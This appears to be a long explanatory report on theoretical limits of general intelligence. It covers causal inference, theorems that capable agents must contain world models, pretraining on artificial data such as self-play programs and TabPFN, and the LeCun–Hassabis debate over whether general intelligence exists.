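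Rapaport objects that they haven't proved this in the way that Alan Turing proved that no program can decide whether every other program will halt. Much of their evidence is that *known* mathematics can't model complex systems, and they cite the opinions of eminent physicists for the claim that no future mathematics will. AGI also doesn't have to copy a brain, since it could produce similar results by other means. It needs to match only the range of human ability, not one particular person.

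The first objection is correct, but it overlooks that a task can be logically possible and hopeless in practice. Predicting the cipher stream is such a task, even though we know the mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore give up the claim of logical impossibility and argue that intelligence requires computations of that kind. They would then have to explain how people manage to be intelligent. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, makes a similar point. If these theorems ruled out machine intelligence, the same reasoning would apply to the brain as a physical system, yet brains work. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, but that doesn't help their case unless brains can do something that no computer could.

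Rapaport's best argument is that useful models are always partial. A balloonist needs to know how hot air behaves, and knowing where each atom is would only get in the way. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport suggests comparing the total number of serious accidents for each, since the cars might avoid some human mistakes and make new ones.

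Conversation was one of their main examples. They claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Either way, the claim about data now looks badly mistaken.

Their point about exponential drift is more serious, because it is true of chaotic systems. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful prediction. This limits exact predictions by people as well as machines, but Finzi and colleagues note that a limited observer can still learn how often a chaotic system will be in each kind of state. For example, a forecaster can say which months are usually wet without being able to say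 whether it will rain on a given day next year.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Some tasks are hard even when we have an exact model. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for a vast range of other problems. Computer scientists don't expect such a method to exist. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a well-known example. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. As Arbital points out, cases that come up in practice often have regularities that make them much easier, or have good approximate solutions. A delivery company can usually accept a route slightly longer than the best one.

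Arbital gives the example of protein folding. Finding the lowest-energy shape for any chain of amino acids is, roughly speaking, NP-hard. No known physical process solves NP-hard problems quickly either, so some chains presumably never reach their lowest-energy shape. But living things use proteins that fold reliably, and biologists mostly want to predict those. Similarly, programmers write many programs that obviously halt, even though Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

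Ciphers are different because their designers need nearly every case to be hard. If even one key in a thousand were easy to find, nobody would trust the cipher. A one-way function must therefore be hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs, not just on the worst ones. Hard cases in nature usually have no such designer, but they aren't necessarily rare, as rule 30 shows.

Arbital also warns against dismissing every impossibility result as irrelevant to the real world. The second law of thermodynamics, which it treats as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, rules out perpetual motion machines. The limits from cryptography probably apply in practice too, since banks and governments rely on them. People who want to read an encrypted message usually try to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over, neither of which a pure predictor can do.

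## Causal structure and agents that must act

A predictor only needs to know which things occur together, but an agent also needs to know what will happen if it changes something. Even unlimited observation may not be enough to learn this.

Suppose a machine has a lever and a motor. Let X be 1 when the lever is up, and Y be 1 when the motor is running. In one kind of machine, the lever controls the motor. The lever is up half the time, and the motor matches it 90% of the time. In another kind, the motor moves the lever, which is only an indicator. The motor runs half the time, and the lever matches it 90% of the time.

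Someone who only watches the two machines sees the same frequencies in both. The lever is up with the motor running 45% of the time, the lever is down with the motor off 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time. But if we push the lever up by hand, the motor runs with probability 0.9 in the first machine and 0.5 in the second.

This matters when the agent has something to gain. If a running motor is worth 1 and pushing the lever subtracts 0.1, pushing is worth 0.8 in the first machine and 0.4 in the second, while leaving the lever alone is worth 0.5 in both. The agent can find out which machine it has by pushing. The motor is about 357 times as likely to run after every one of ten pushes in the first machine as in the second. But the agent can't safely test the machine this way if the first push might be fatal.

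### Interventions and the causal hierarchy theorem

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention* replaces the rules for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. In the first machine, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X with a 10% chance of error. Setting X to 1 replaces the coin toss with a constant, and Y still copies X. In the second machine, Y is the coin toss and X copies Y, so setting X to 1 removes the copying rule and Y remains a coin toss.

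The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causal models into three levels. Observational questions ask what we will see, interventional questions ask what will happen if we set a variable, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which shows that knowing the answer to every question at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level.

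*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal statement. For a given model, the higher level *collapses* to the lower one if every model that matches it on the lower level also matches it on the higher one. Such models have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), observations never determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions. The two machines show why. When the lever is down, we don't see what the motor would have done if someone had pushed the lever up. The lever is up and the motor is running 45% of the time. The lever is down 50% of the time, and depending on some hidden cause, the motor could run in all of those cases or in none of them if someone pushed the lever up. The records alone therefore allow any probability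 from 0.45 to 0.95 that the motor runs when we push the lever up.

This is a kind of no-free-lunch theorem for causes. The data don't determine the results of actions that nobody took, just as they don't determine the labels of unseen inputs in Wolpert's theorem. More observations of the same kind don't help here, whereas a predictor in Wolpert's setting has nothing left to guess once it has seen every input. Observation does narrow the range of possible answers, though, and an experiment or background knowledge can settle the question. If we know that the motor can't move the lever and that nothing else affects both, 0.9 is the only possible value left.

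### What modular causes buy

A causal model can also be far shorter than a table of every possible combination of events. Suppose a factory has 30 valves, switches and motors, each either on or off. A table with the probability of every combination needs 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers. If each variable has at most three direct causes, and no hidden factor affects two of them, we only need each variable's probability of being on for each setting of its causes. Three causes have 2³ = 8 settings, so 30 × 8 = 240 numbers are enough. The probability of any combination is the product of 30 factors, one for each variable, which is its probability of being on given its causes, or one minus that probability if it is off.

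We can use the same 240 numbers to calculate the probabilities after setting any of the variables by hand. We can leave each variable alone, switch it on or switch it off, so there are 3³⁰ (about 206 trillion) possibilities. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that we might naively expect to need a separate table for each. With a causal model, we do the same multiplication but leave out the factors for the variables we set. In the first machine, the probability that the lever is up and the motor is running is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If we push the lever up ourselves, we drop the 0.5 and get 0.9.

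The saving requires each variable to have few direct causes, which is plausible because physical laws are local. It also requires knowing which way the causes run. We could describe the first machine as a motor that moves its own lever. This description also takes three numbers and fits the records equally well, but it leads to the wrong prediction about what happens when an agent pushes the lever.

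A correct model of one place would be of little use in another if all the rules were different there. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, offers two hypotheses about why this usually doesn't happen. The first is that the world consists of *independent causal mechanisms*. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "independent": changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the second sense means that compressing the descriptions of two mechanisms together saves no space over compressing them separately. The variables can still be strongly related even when the mechanisms are independent.

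The other hypothesis, *sparse mechanism shift*, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Suppose a new operator keeps the first machine's lever up 80% of the time. In the correct description, only the probability that the lever is up changes, from 0.5 to 0.8. In the reversed description, all three numbers change. The motor runs 74% of the time instead of 50%. The chance that the lever is up rises from 90% to about 97% when the motor is running, and from 10% to about 31% when it is off.

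A learner can use this difference to work out the direction of cause, which neither set of records would show alone. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a scoring method based on this idea and proves that it identifies the whole causal structure with high probability if the hypothesis holds. The paper also notes that learning under arbitrary changes is impossible.

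The evidence that real changes are sparse is weaker than the theory built on it. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a physical example in which a child provides the cause and a light barrier measures the effect. Replacing the child changes one mechanism, and moving the barrier changes the other. Imitating a change in the reversed description would require making both changes at once and matching them exactly, which is unlikely to happen by accident. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that a causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause, as with the new operator, but other changes don't guarantee this advantage. If someone disconnects the motor from the lever so that the motor runs half the time regardless of the lever's position, two of the three numbers change in either description. These results mostly show what follows from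 sparse change and don't measure how common it is.

The hypothesis of independent mechanisms is least plausible where other agents are involved. Richens and Everitt cite a result that the hypothesis amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data. For example, if a shop raises its prices, customers may change how they choose what to buy, so a change in one mechanism changes another.

Where mechanisms stay the same, they provide a partial answer to the argument from traps. An agent can learn how each mechanism works in a safe place, then combine what it has learned to predict a danger it has never met. Someone who knows that a gas burns and that a pilot light is a flame can predict an explosion without having seen one. The prediction still assumes that both mechanisms work the same way in a new room, so it doesn't escape Hume's problem.

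### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the answers to nearly all the questions about causes that the causal hierarchy theorem concerns. This holds even though the agent is only required to choose well, not to answer those questions.

In their setting, the agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The decision doesn't affect the relevant part of the world, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. Somebody then intervenes by fixing, shifting or flipping a variable, or by choosing randomly among several interventions. The agent knows what has changed but can't train in the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient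 has received a particular drug. An agent that doesn't know what has changed faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in all conditions. For almost all tasks of this kind, the best decisions under all the interventions and mixtures determine the causal model of every variable that affects the reward, including hidden ones. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can calculate good decisions for any intervention and any goal that depends on the same variables.

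The proof uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose it can take a sure payment of 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if the motor is running. Someone pushes the lever up and, with probability *q*, leaves the motor alone; otherwise, they also hold the motor still. The motor then runs with probability 0.9*q* in the first machine and 0.5*q* in the second. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, a perfect agent switches to the bet at *q* = 1/3 in the first machine and at *q* = 0.6 in the second. Someone who sees only the agent's decisions can therefore work out what pushing the lever does.

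An imperfect agent's switching point is less precise. If its regret is at most 0.05, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.28 and 0.39 in the first machine, and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the machines can still be told apart by its decisions. The general proof fixes all the variables except one to isolate the effect of that variable's direct causes, and works backwards from the reward to more distant causes.

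Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which could cause the other. The agent's regret was at most 30% of the difference in expected reward between its two options. The method recovered the correct causal structure from the agent's decisions alone about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers simulated the agent by calculating the best decisions and adding errors, so the test shows that the method can extract a causal model from good decisions, but not that a learning system would acquire one.

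The theorem implies that a system trained on unlimited records from one of the two machines can't cope with every change unless it has another way to find out whether the lever or the motor is the cause. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the problem of adapting to new conditions. Sometimes a little more data is enough to identify the cause. If someone makes the motor run more often and the lever is then up more often too, the motor must affect the lever.

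### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goal instead of its environment, and let its actions affect what happens next. Their question, whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world, goes back to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model.

The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as a door locking permanently behind it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's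 probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate every such P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a sticky door that opens on 90% of tries, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045 when *n* = 101 and 0.0045 when *n* = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. It may still know little about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the error at *n* = 101 can be nearly five times the probability, which is a serious gap if the rare outcomes are the dangerous ones.

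The proof again uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to the other. Before trying the door 100 times, the agent presses one of two buttons. One commits it to the door opening at most *k* times, and the other to more than *k* times. A perfect agent commits to "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 89 and to "at most *k*" from 90 on. We can then estimate the probability that the door opens as (90 − ½)/100 = 0.895 from the button presses alone.

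An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. To reach a state immediately, it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there, not whether that action works 20% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such one-step goals reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested the procedure on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which also fail at some goals.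 But the agents already planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment can't show that agents built without one acquire one.

The agents in the two theorems need different amounts of causal knowledge. If the lever and motor both change within a single step, the probabilities of moving between states may not reveal which one causes the other. An agent can still plan perfectly with those probabilities, and needs to know the direction of causation only if someone might change how the machine works. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

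### What the theorems do not promise

Both results show what a widely competent agent must have learned, but they don't show that any agent can learn it. Richens and colleagues draw the pessimistic conclusion that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Suppose a cipher stream decides which of two safes will open each day. An agent that reliably chose the right safe would be predicting the cipher, which no practical agent can do. Richens and Everitt likewise point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, however strong its incentive.

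The theorems show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model or that we would find anything resembling one inside it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. In that weak sense, the conclusion is less surprising than the titles of the two papers suggest. But it still means that an agent can't be good at many long tasks without having acquired the information somehow.

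*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although its choices yield a less accurate estimate of it. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

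*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. The proof treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a 90% chance and the agent picks the other with probability *w*, its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.8*w*, a relative loss of about 0.89*w*. An agent whose relative loss on such bets is at most 5% must therefore pick the less likely outcome less than 6% of the time. When the outcomes are almost equally likely, picking the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success, so good performance reveals little about what the agent knows.

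If the agent can't see the full state, its choices may not reveal the underlying probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves that the agent must still remember enough to distinguish past events that lead to clearly different predictions. Even when the agent sees the full state, its choices don't reveal counterfactuals. Suppose each of two medicines cures half of all patients. They might cure the same half or opposite halves, and an agent can choose optimally between them for new patients without knowing which.

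A more basic criticism is that no real agent meets the theorems' standard. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that guarantees over all goals are generally unattainable when the world is far bigger than the agent. It uses good performance on a small set of goals to certify only part of the agent's model. This seems to better describe a system that is competent at many things but not everything.

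The pessimistic conclusion about AI is also weaker because, as Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test. An agent that never has to choose between the two safes can ignore the cipher, and an agent can run a factory without modelling every atom in the motors.

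## Predictors trained only on artificial data

Text, photographs and music could each have plenty of structure without sharing any. One way to test whether they share some is to train a predictor only on artificial data and measure its loss on all three. Computers store all three as *bytes*, which have 256 possible values, so a predictor that gives every value equal probability has a loss of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. If every possible file were equally likely, no predictor could have an expected loss below 8, whatever its training. If a predictor trained only on artificial data has a loss well below 8 on many kinds of natural files, those files must have something in common that its design or training data captures.

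In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction. The networks could predict the output of algorithmic processes that were not in their training data. Bloem (2025) extended the idea to real data in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. Bloem passed random characters through networks with random weights, which adds repetitions and other patterns, and trained a predictor on the results. On six simple datasets, the predictor's loss was always below 8 bits per character, and larger versions did better.

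On some of the six, but not others, it also beat a *Markov model*, which predicts by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the same sequence. Such counting needs no training, so a loss somewhat below 8 bits may only reflect repetition within real sequences.

Bloem accepts that this training must make a predictor worse on some data, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires, and assumes only that the data we care about came from a computation with random input. A proof shows that repeated passes through random networks can imitate any program, because each network has some chance of carrying out the program's next step. But the guarantee weakens with every step. If that chance were one in a million, the guarantee for a 1,000-step program would allow about 20,000 bits of extra loss. Bloem's training sequences contain only 4,096 bits each, so the case for the method depends on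 the experiments.

### Choosing programs for the learner

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two neural networks together, both starting from random weights. The *generator* writes programs, a simulated computer runs them, and the *learner* predicts each byte of the output from the bytes before it. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations of them. For example, the program +[.++] adds 1 to a number in memory, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Programs can also read random bytes. The language can express any computable process. Every string of instructions runs because the computer ignores unmatched brackets, and the computer stops programs that take too long.

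Most programs teach the learner nothing, so the generator needs a reward for finding useful ones. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict, but mixing in random bytes can make output arbitrarily hard to predict without teaching the learner anything.

They instead reward a program if training on its output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have already been moving. Suppose the learner had only two weights. Over the second half of training so far, the first rose by 3 and the second did not change. Ignoring a scaling factor, the reward for an output that would raise the first weight by 2 is 3 × 2 = 6. The reward is 0 for an output that would change only the second weight, and also for one the learner already predicts perfectly, since it would change neither weight. Random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction over time,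 so their reward should be small.

The reward ignores the sign, so an output that would *lower* the first weight by 2 also earns 6. Ignoring the sign doesn't fit the idea of building on past progress, but it gave lower losses than a signed version on most of the data tested.

Each round also replays some old programs and tries small mutations of successful ones. By round 512, after about half a million new programs, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences (with numbers that wrap around at 256). The researchers found none of these in 164 million programs drawn at random.

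### Losses on real data

The table compares self-play with the first of two baselines, a learner of the same design trained on random programs. Each position in a random program is equally likely to hold any of the 18 instructions or an end marker, so each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less likely, much as in Solomonoff's weighting. The losses are in bits per byte, and each comes from averaging the predictions of four separately trained learners with a million weights each. The exponents, which come from models of several sizes, describe how fast the loss falls with more computing.

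| Data | Loss, self-play | Loss, random programs | Exponent, self-play | Published exponents, training on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Recorded speech, 8-bit | 2.27 | 3.93 | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
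| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 0.249 | none found |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | – | – |

Both methods do slightly worse than uniform guessing on random bytes, as they must on average, but self-play does far better than guessing on everything else. Ordinary compression programs had already shown that real files are not uniformly random. But the same four networks work on all of these domains without having been trained on any of them, which is good evidence that the domains share some structure.

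The shared structure may still be elementary. A loss of 5.34 bits equals the uncertainty of choosing among about 40 equally likely characters, so these learners capture very little of the structure of English. Some of their advantage over guessing presumably comes from assigning higher probability to bytes that were common earlier in the passage.

Cowsik and colleagues fit the loss for each kind of data with the formula

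L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that the loss approaches, and b is the exponent. With b = 0.123, halving the distance to the floor takes about 280 times as much computing. With b = 0.435 it takes about five times as much. A high exponent doesn't imply a low loss, because each dataset has its own floor. The researchers expect these floors to be higher than for models trained on natural data, since no amount of self-play can supply particular facts, such as how the French spell "bread".

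They note that their exponents are broadly similar to those from ordinary training, and cautiously suggest that much of the improvement in ordinary training may also come from universal structure. The comparison supports this only weakly. Two curves can fall at the same rate towards different floors for different reasons, and the exponents are not very stable. For the same photographs, the exponent is only 0.066 when the three colour values of each pixel are stored next to each other in the file.

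DNA has by far the highest exponent, but probably for reasons that have little to do with biology. The file uses only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case. Learning this alone can take a predictor from 8 bits per symbol to 3, and the random-program baseline reaches 3.02. Lower case usually marks repetitive stretches, so the case rarely changes from one letter to the next. A predictor that predicts the case will stay the same needs little more than 2 bits, and self-play reaches 2.29.

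### How much natural data leaked in

The learner never trains on natural data, but the researchers chose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of a penalty on the generator based on the average loss on web text and DNA. They disclose this leak, and it seems too small to explain the results. Even if they had compared 10,000 combinations of settings, a weighted average of all 10,000 learners, with no tuning, would lose at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, more than the best one over the entire test data. The advantage over guessing on web text is 2.66 bits per byte.

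The leak matters more for the exponents, because training all 10,000 learners would take 10,000 times as much computing. The researchers also chose their reward after trying several at small scale, which may have leaked a little more information.

### What the baselines show

Cowsik and colleagues conclude from the first baseline that access to every possible program isn't enough and training has to concentrate on useful ones. Solomonoff's guarantee would also cover the random programs, but only for a predictor with unlimited time.

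It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the reward. In one test, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that a program's reward no longer depended on its own output. The loss on web text rose from 5.34 to 5.96, still far below the 7.75 for random programs. About three-quarters of the improvement on web text therefore remained without a meaningful reward, compared with a little over a third for photographs. Replay and mutation may account for some of the remaining improvement, since they also change the mix of programs.

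The second baseline uses artificial grammars, which are random sets of rules for building strings from smaller parts, much as English builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Learners trained on these strings did better than self-play on text and code, and substantially worse on images, music and speech. One would expect this from a bias specialised for phrases within phrases, which are common in text and code but not in sound waves.

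### Loss and competence

A low loss per byte is a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose a 1,000-byte solution to a physics problem ends in a one-digit answer. Raising the probability of the right digit from 10% to 100% lowers the total loss by about 3.3 bits. Predicting the spelling better by 0.01 bits per byte lowers it by 10 bits but leaves the answer as uncertain as before.

Cowsik and colleagues therefore also tested the learner on six small tasks, which it had to learn from examples in its input with its weights fixed. With enough examples, it got nearly everything right when reversing a string, looking up pairs in a list, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. More examples also made it better at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers. After about four examples of addition, it began to get the lower four binary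 digits of the sum right, and by about eight, the upper four. The learner trained on grammars did well only at looking up pairs, and the one trained on random programs hardly learned from the examples.

The learner can apply these skills to new cases, which low loss alone would not show. But a short program can do each of the six tasks, so they are much closer to the training data than a question about history would be. The models are also small, with fewer than 25 million weights each, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

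Self-play may be more useful as preparation for training on real data. A learner that started from self-play needed 320 million bytes of sound recordings before its training levelled off, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. This comparison excludes the self-play itself, which ran for up to 34 billion bytes, though the same learner also had a head start on text and images.

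### Tables from random causal models

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. TabPFN is a practical tool for predicting a missing column in a table, such as whether each borrower repaid a loan.

Each table comes from a random structural causal model. The rules connecting the variables include small neural networks and decision trees with random settings. Running the model once gives one row. The researchers' program then picks some variables as input columns and another as the column to predict, and hides part of that column for TabPFN to fill in. Training took about two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

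A user gives the trained network a real table, including the rows with known answers, and the network predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. The main tests covered 29 datasets where the answer is a category and 28 where it is a number. None had more than 10,000 rows, 500 columns or ten categories. The competing methods, which had to train on each dataset separately, included linear models, support vector machines, ordinary neural networks and several methods based on decision trees. Of these, CatBoost, a tree method, was the strongest with default settings.

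| Task and settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Categories, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers, default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

On this scale, the best method on a dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so small differences can look large. When the task is to predict a category, the underlying measure is roughly how often a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the worst method did this 80% of the time and the best 90%, the gap of 0.187 in the first row would be less than two percentage points. TabPFN's speed is more striking. With default settings, it averaged 2.8 seconds on the category tasks and still beat methods that had been tuned for four hours.

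CatBoost did better on some datasets, and Hollmann and colleagues expect it and similar methods to do better on larger tables and where the numbers to predict change very abruptly. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a 2026 study, finds no general advantage in medicine for pretrained networks of this kind.

The artificial tables contain many of the abrupt jumps that usually give decision trees an advantage over neural networks, so TabPFN can learn to model them during training. The jumps are there because the researchers chose rules that they expected to produce realistic tables. They also adjusted the mix of rules by testing on real datasets, though not the ones in the final tests. TabPFN's success is therefore evidence that many real tables resemble the ones experts would design. It is weaker evidence than self-play on whether an undirected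 search would find the same structure.

This also doesn't show that TabPFN can identify what causes what. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder can extract causal information from the network's middle layers. But the records of the lever and motor in the previous section look the same whichever one is the cause. Given such a table, TabPFN could at best favour whichever causal arrangement was more common among the artificial tables it was trained on.

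### What the network itself contributes

Ebtekar and colleagues object that artificial data can't fully explain why these predictors succeed on new inputs. Even if the training programs follow Solomonoff's weighting exactly, two networks can agree on every sequence in their training data and still make different predictions for an English sentence that wasn't in it.

There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible strings of ten bytes, and 34 billion bytes of training data contain at most 34 billion of them. For most passages of real text, the learner has therefore never seen the same ten bytes before, so something in its design or training method must determine how it extends what it has seen. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend investigating how far successful designs have a nearly universal bias before any training.

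The untrained networks discussed earlier were biased towards repetitive strings, but only slightly on average, and this bias can't explain the results alone either. The learners trained by self-play and those trained on random programs had the same design, yet one group had a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text and the other 7.75, so the choice of training data accounted for most of the better group's improvement over guessing. Plausibly, the network learns a rule from the data, such as "expect what followed this symbol last time", and its design lets it apply the rule to symbols it has never seen together.

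## The dispute over whether human and machine intelligence is general

Some predictors trained only on artificial data did better than guessing on text, photographs, speech and DNA. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of breadth, in machines or in people, amounts to general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

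The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the dispute. LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our belief that we are general "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he said humans "suck" at because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play. Robots still can't do what any cat can, although computers mastered chess and calculus decades ago.

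Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", a Turing machine being an idealised computer that can run any program. He also thought chess supported his side, because people invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

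A month later, at Davos, Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), so he wasn't claiming that AGI had arrived. When he concedes the point about finite systems, he also gives up the two most ambitious claims from the start of this report, that some agent is the best everywhere or good everywhere. He defends only the modest claim, about the environments that actually occur.

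### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues set out the other position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They want any definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and argue that each popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible for a finite system because it covers all computable environments. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can, which they call inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks isn't general. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they object that nobody could test this without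 an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

Their alternative is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build models of the world.

This goal is broader than most of the definitions it is meant to replace. Nearly everyone who uses the term AGI would apply it to a system that could learn to beat every person at every human task. The main difference is that an SAI may learn each skill when it needs it, instead of having them all from the start.

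The measure also needs more detail before anyone can use it. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day and welding in a month, and another does the reverse. Which is faster overall depends on how much each task counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open how to decide which tasks are important. The answer also depends on whether speed is measured by time or by amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play Go far better than any human in three days, but it played millions of games in that time. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play only about 180,000.

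### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, had made a similar argument in a 2017 essay on why an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. He wrote that the no-free-lunch theorem shows there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

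Yudkowsky replied that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. Natural selection never prepared anyone for the Moon, but learning from experience works there too because it has enough in common with the Earth, such as electrons with the same charge. Yudkowsky accepted that people would fail in a universe where the past had no compact relation to the future, but he saw no reason to care about that when judging AI in ours.

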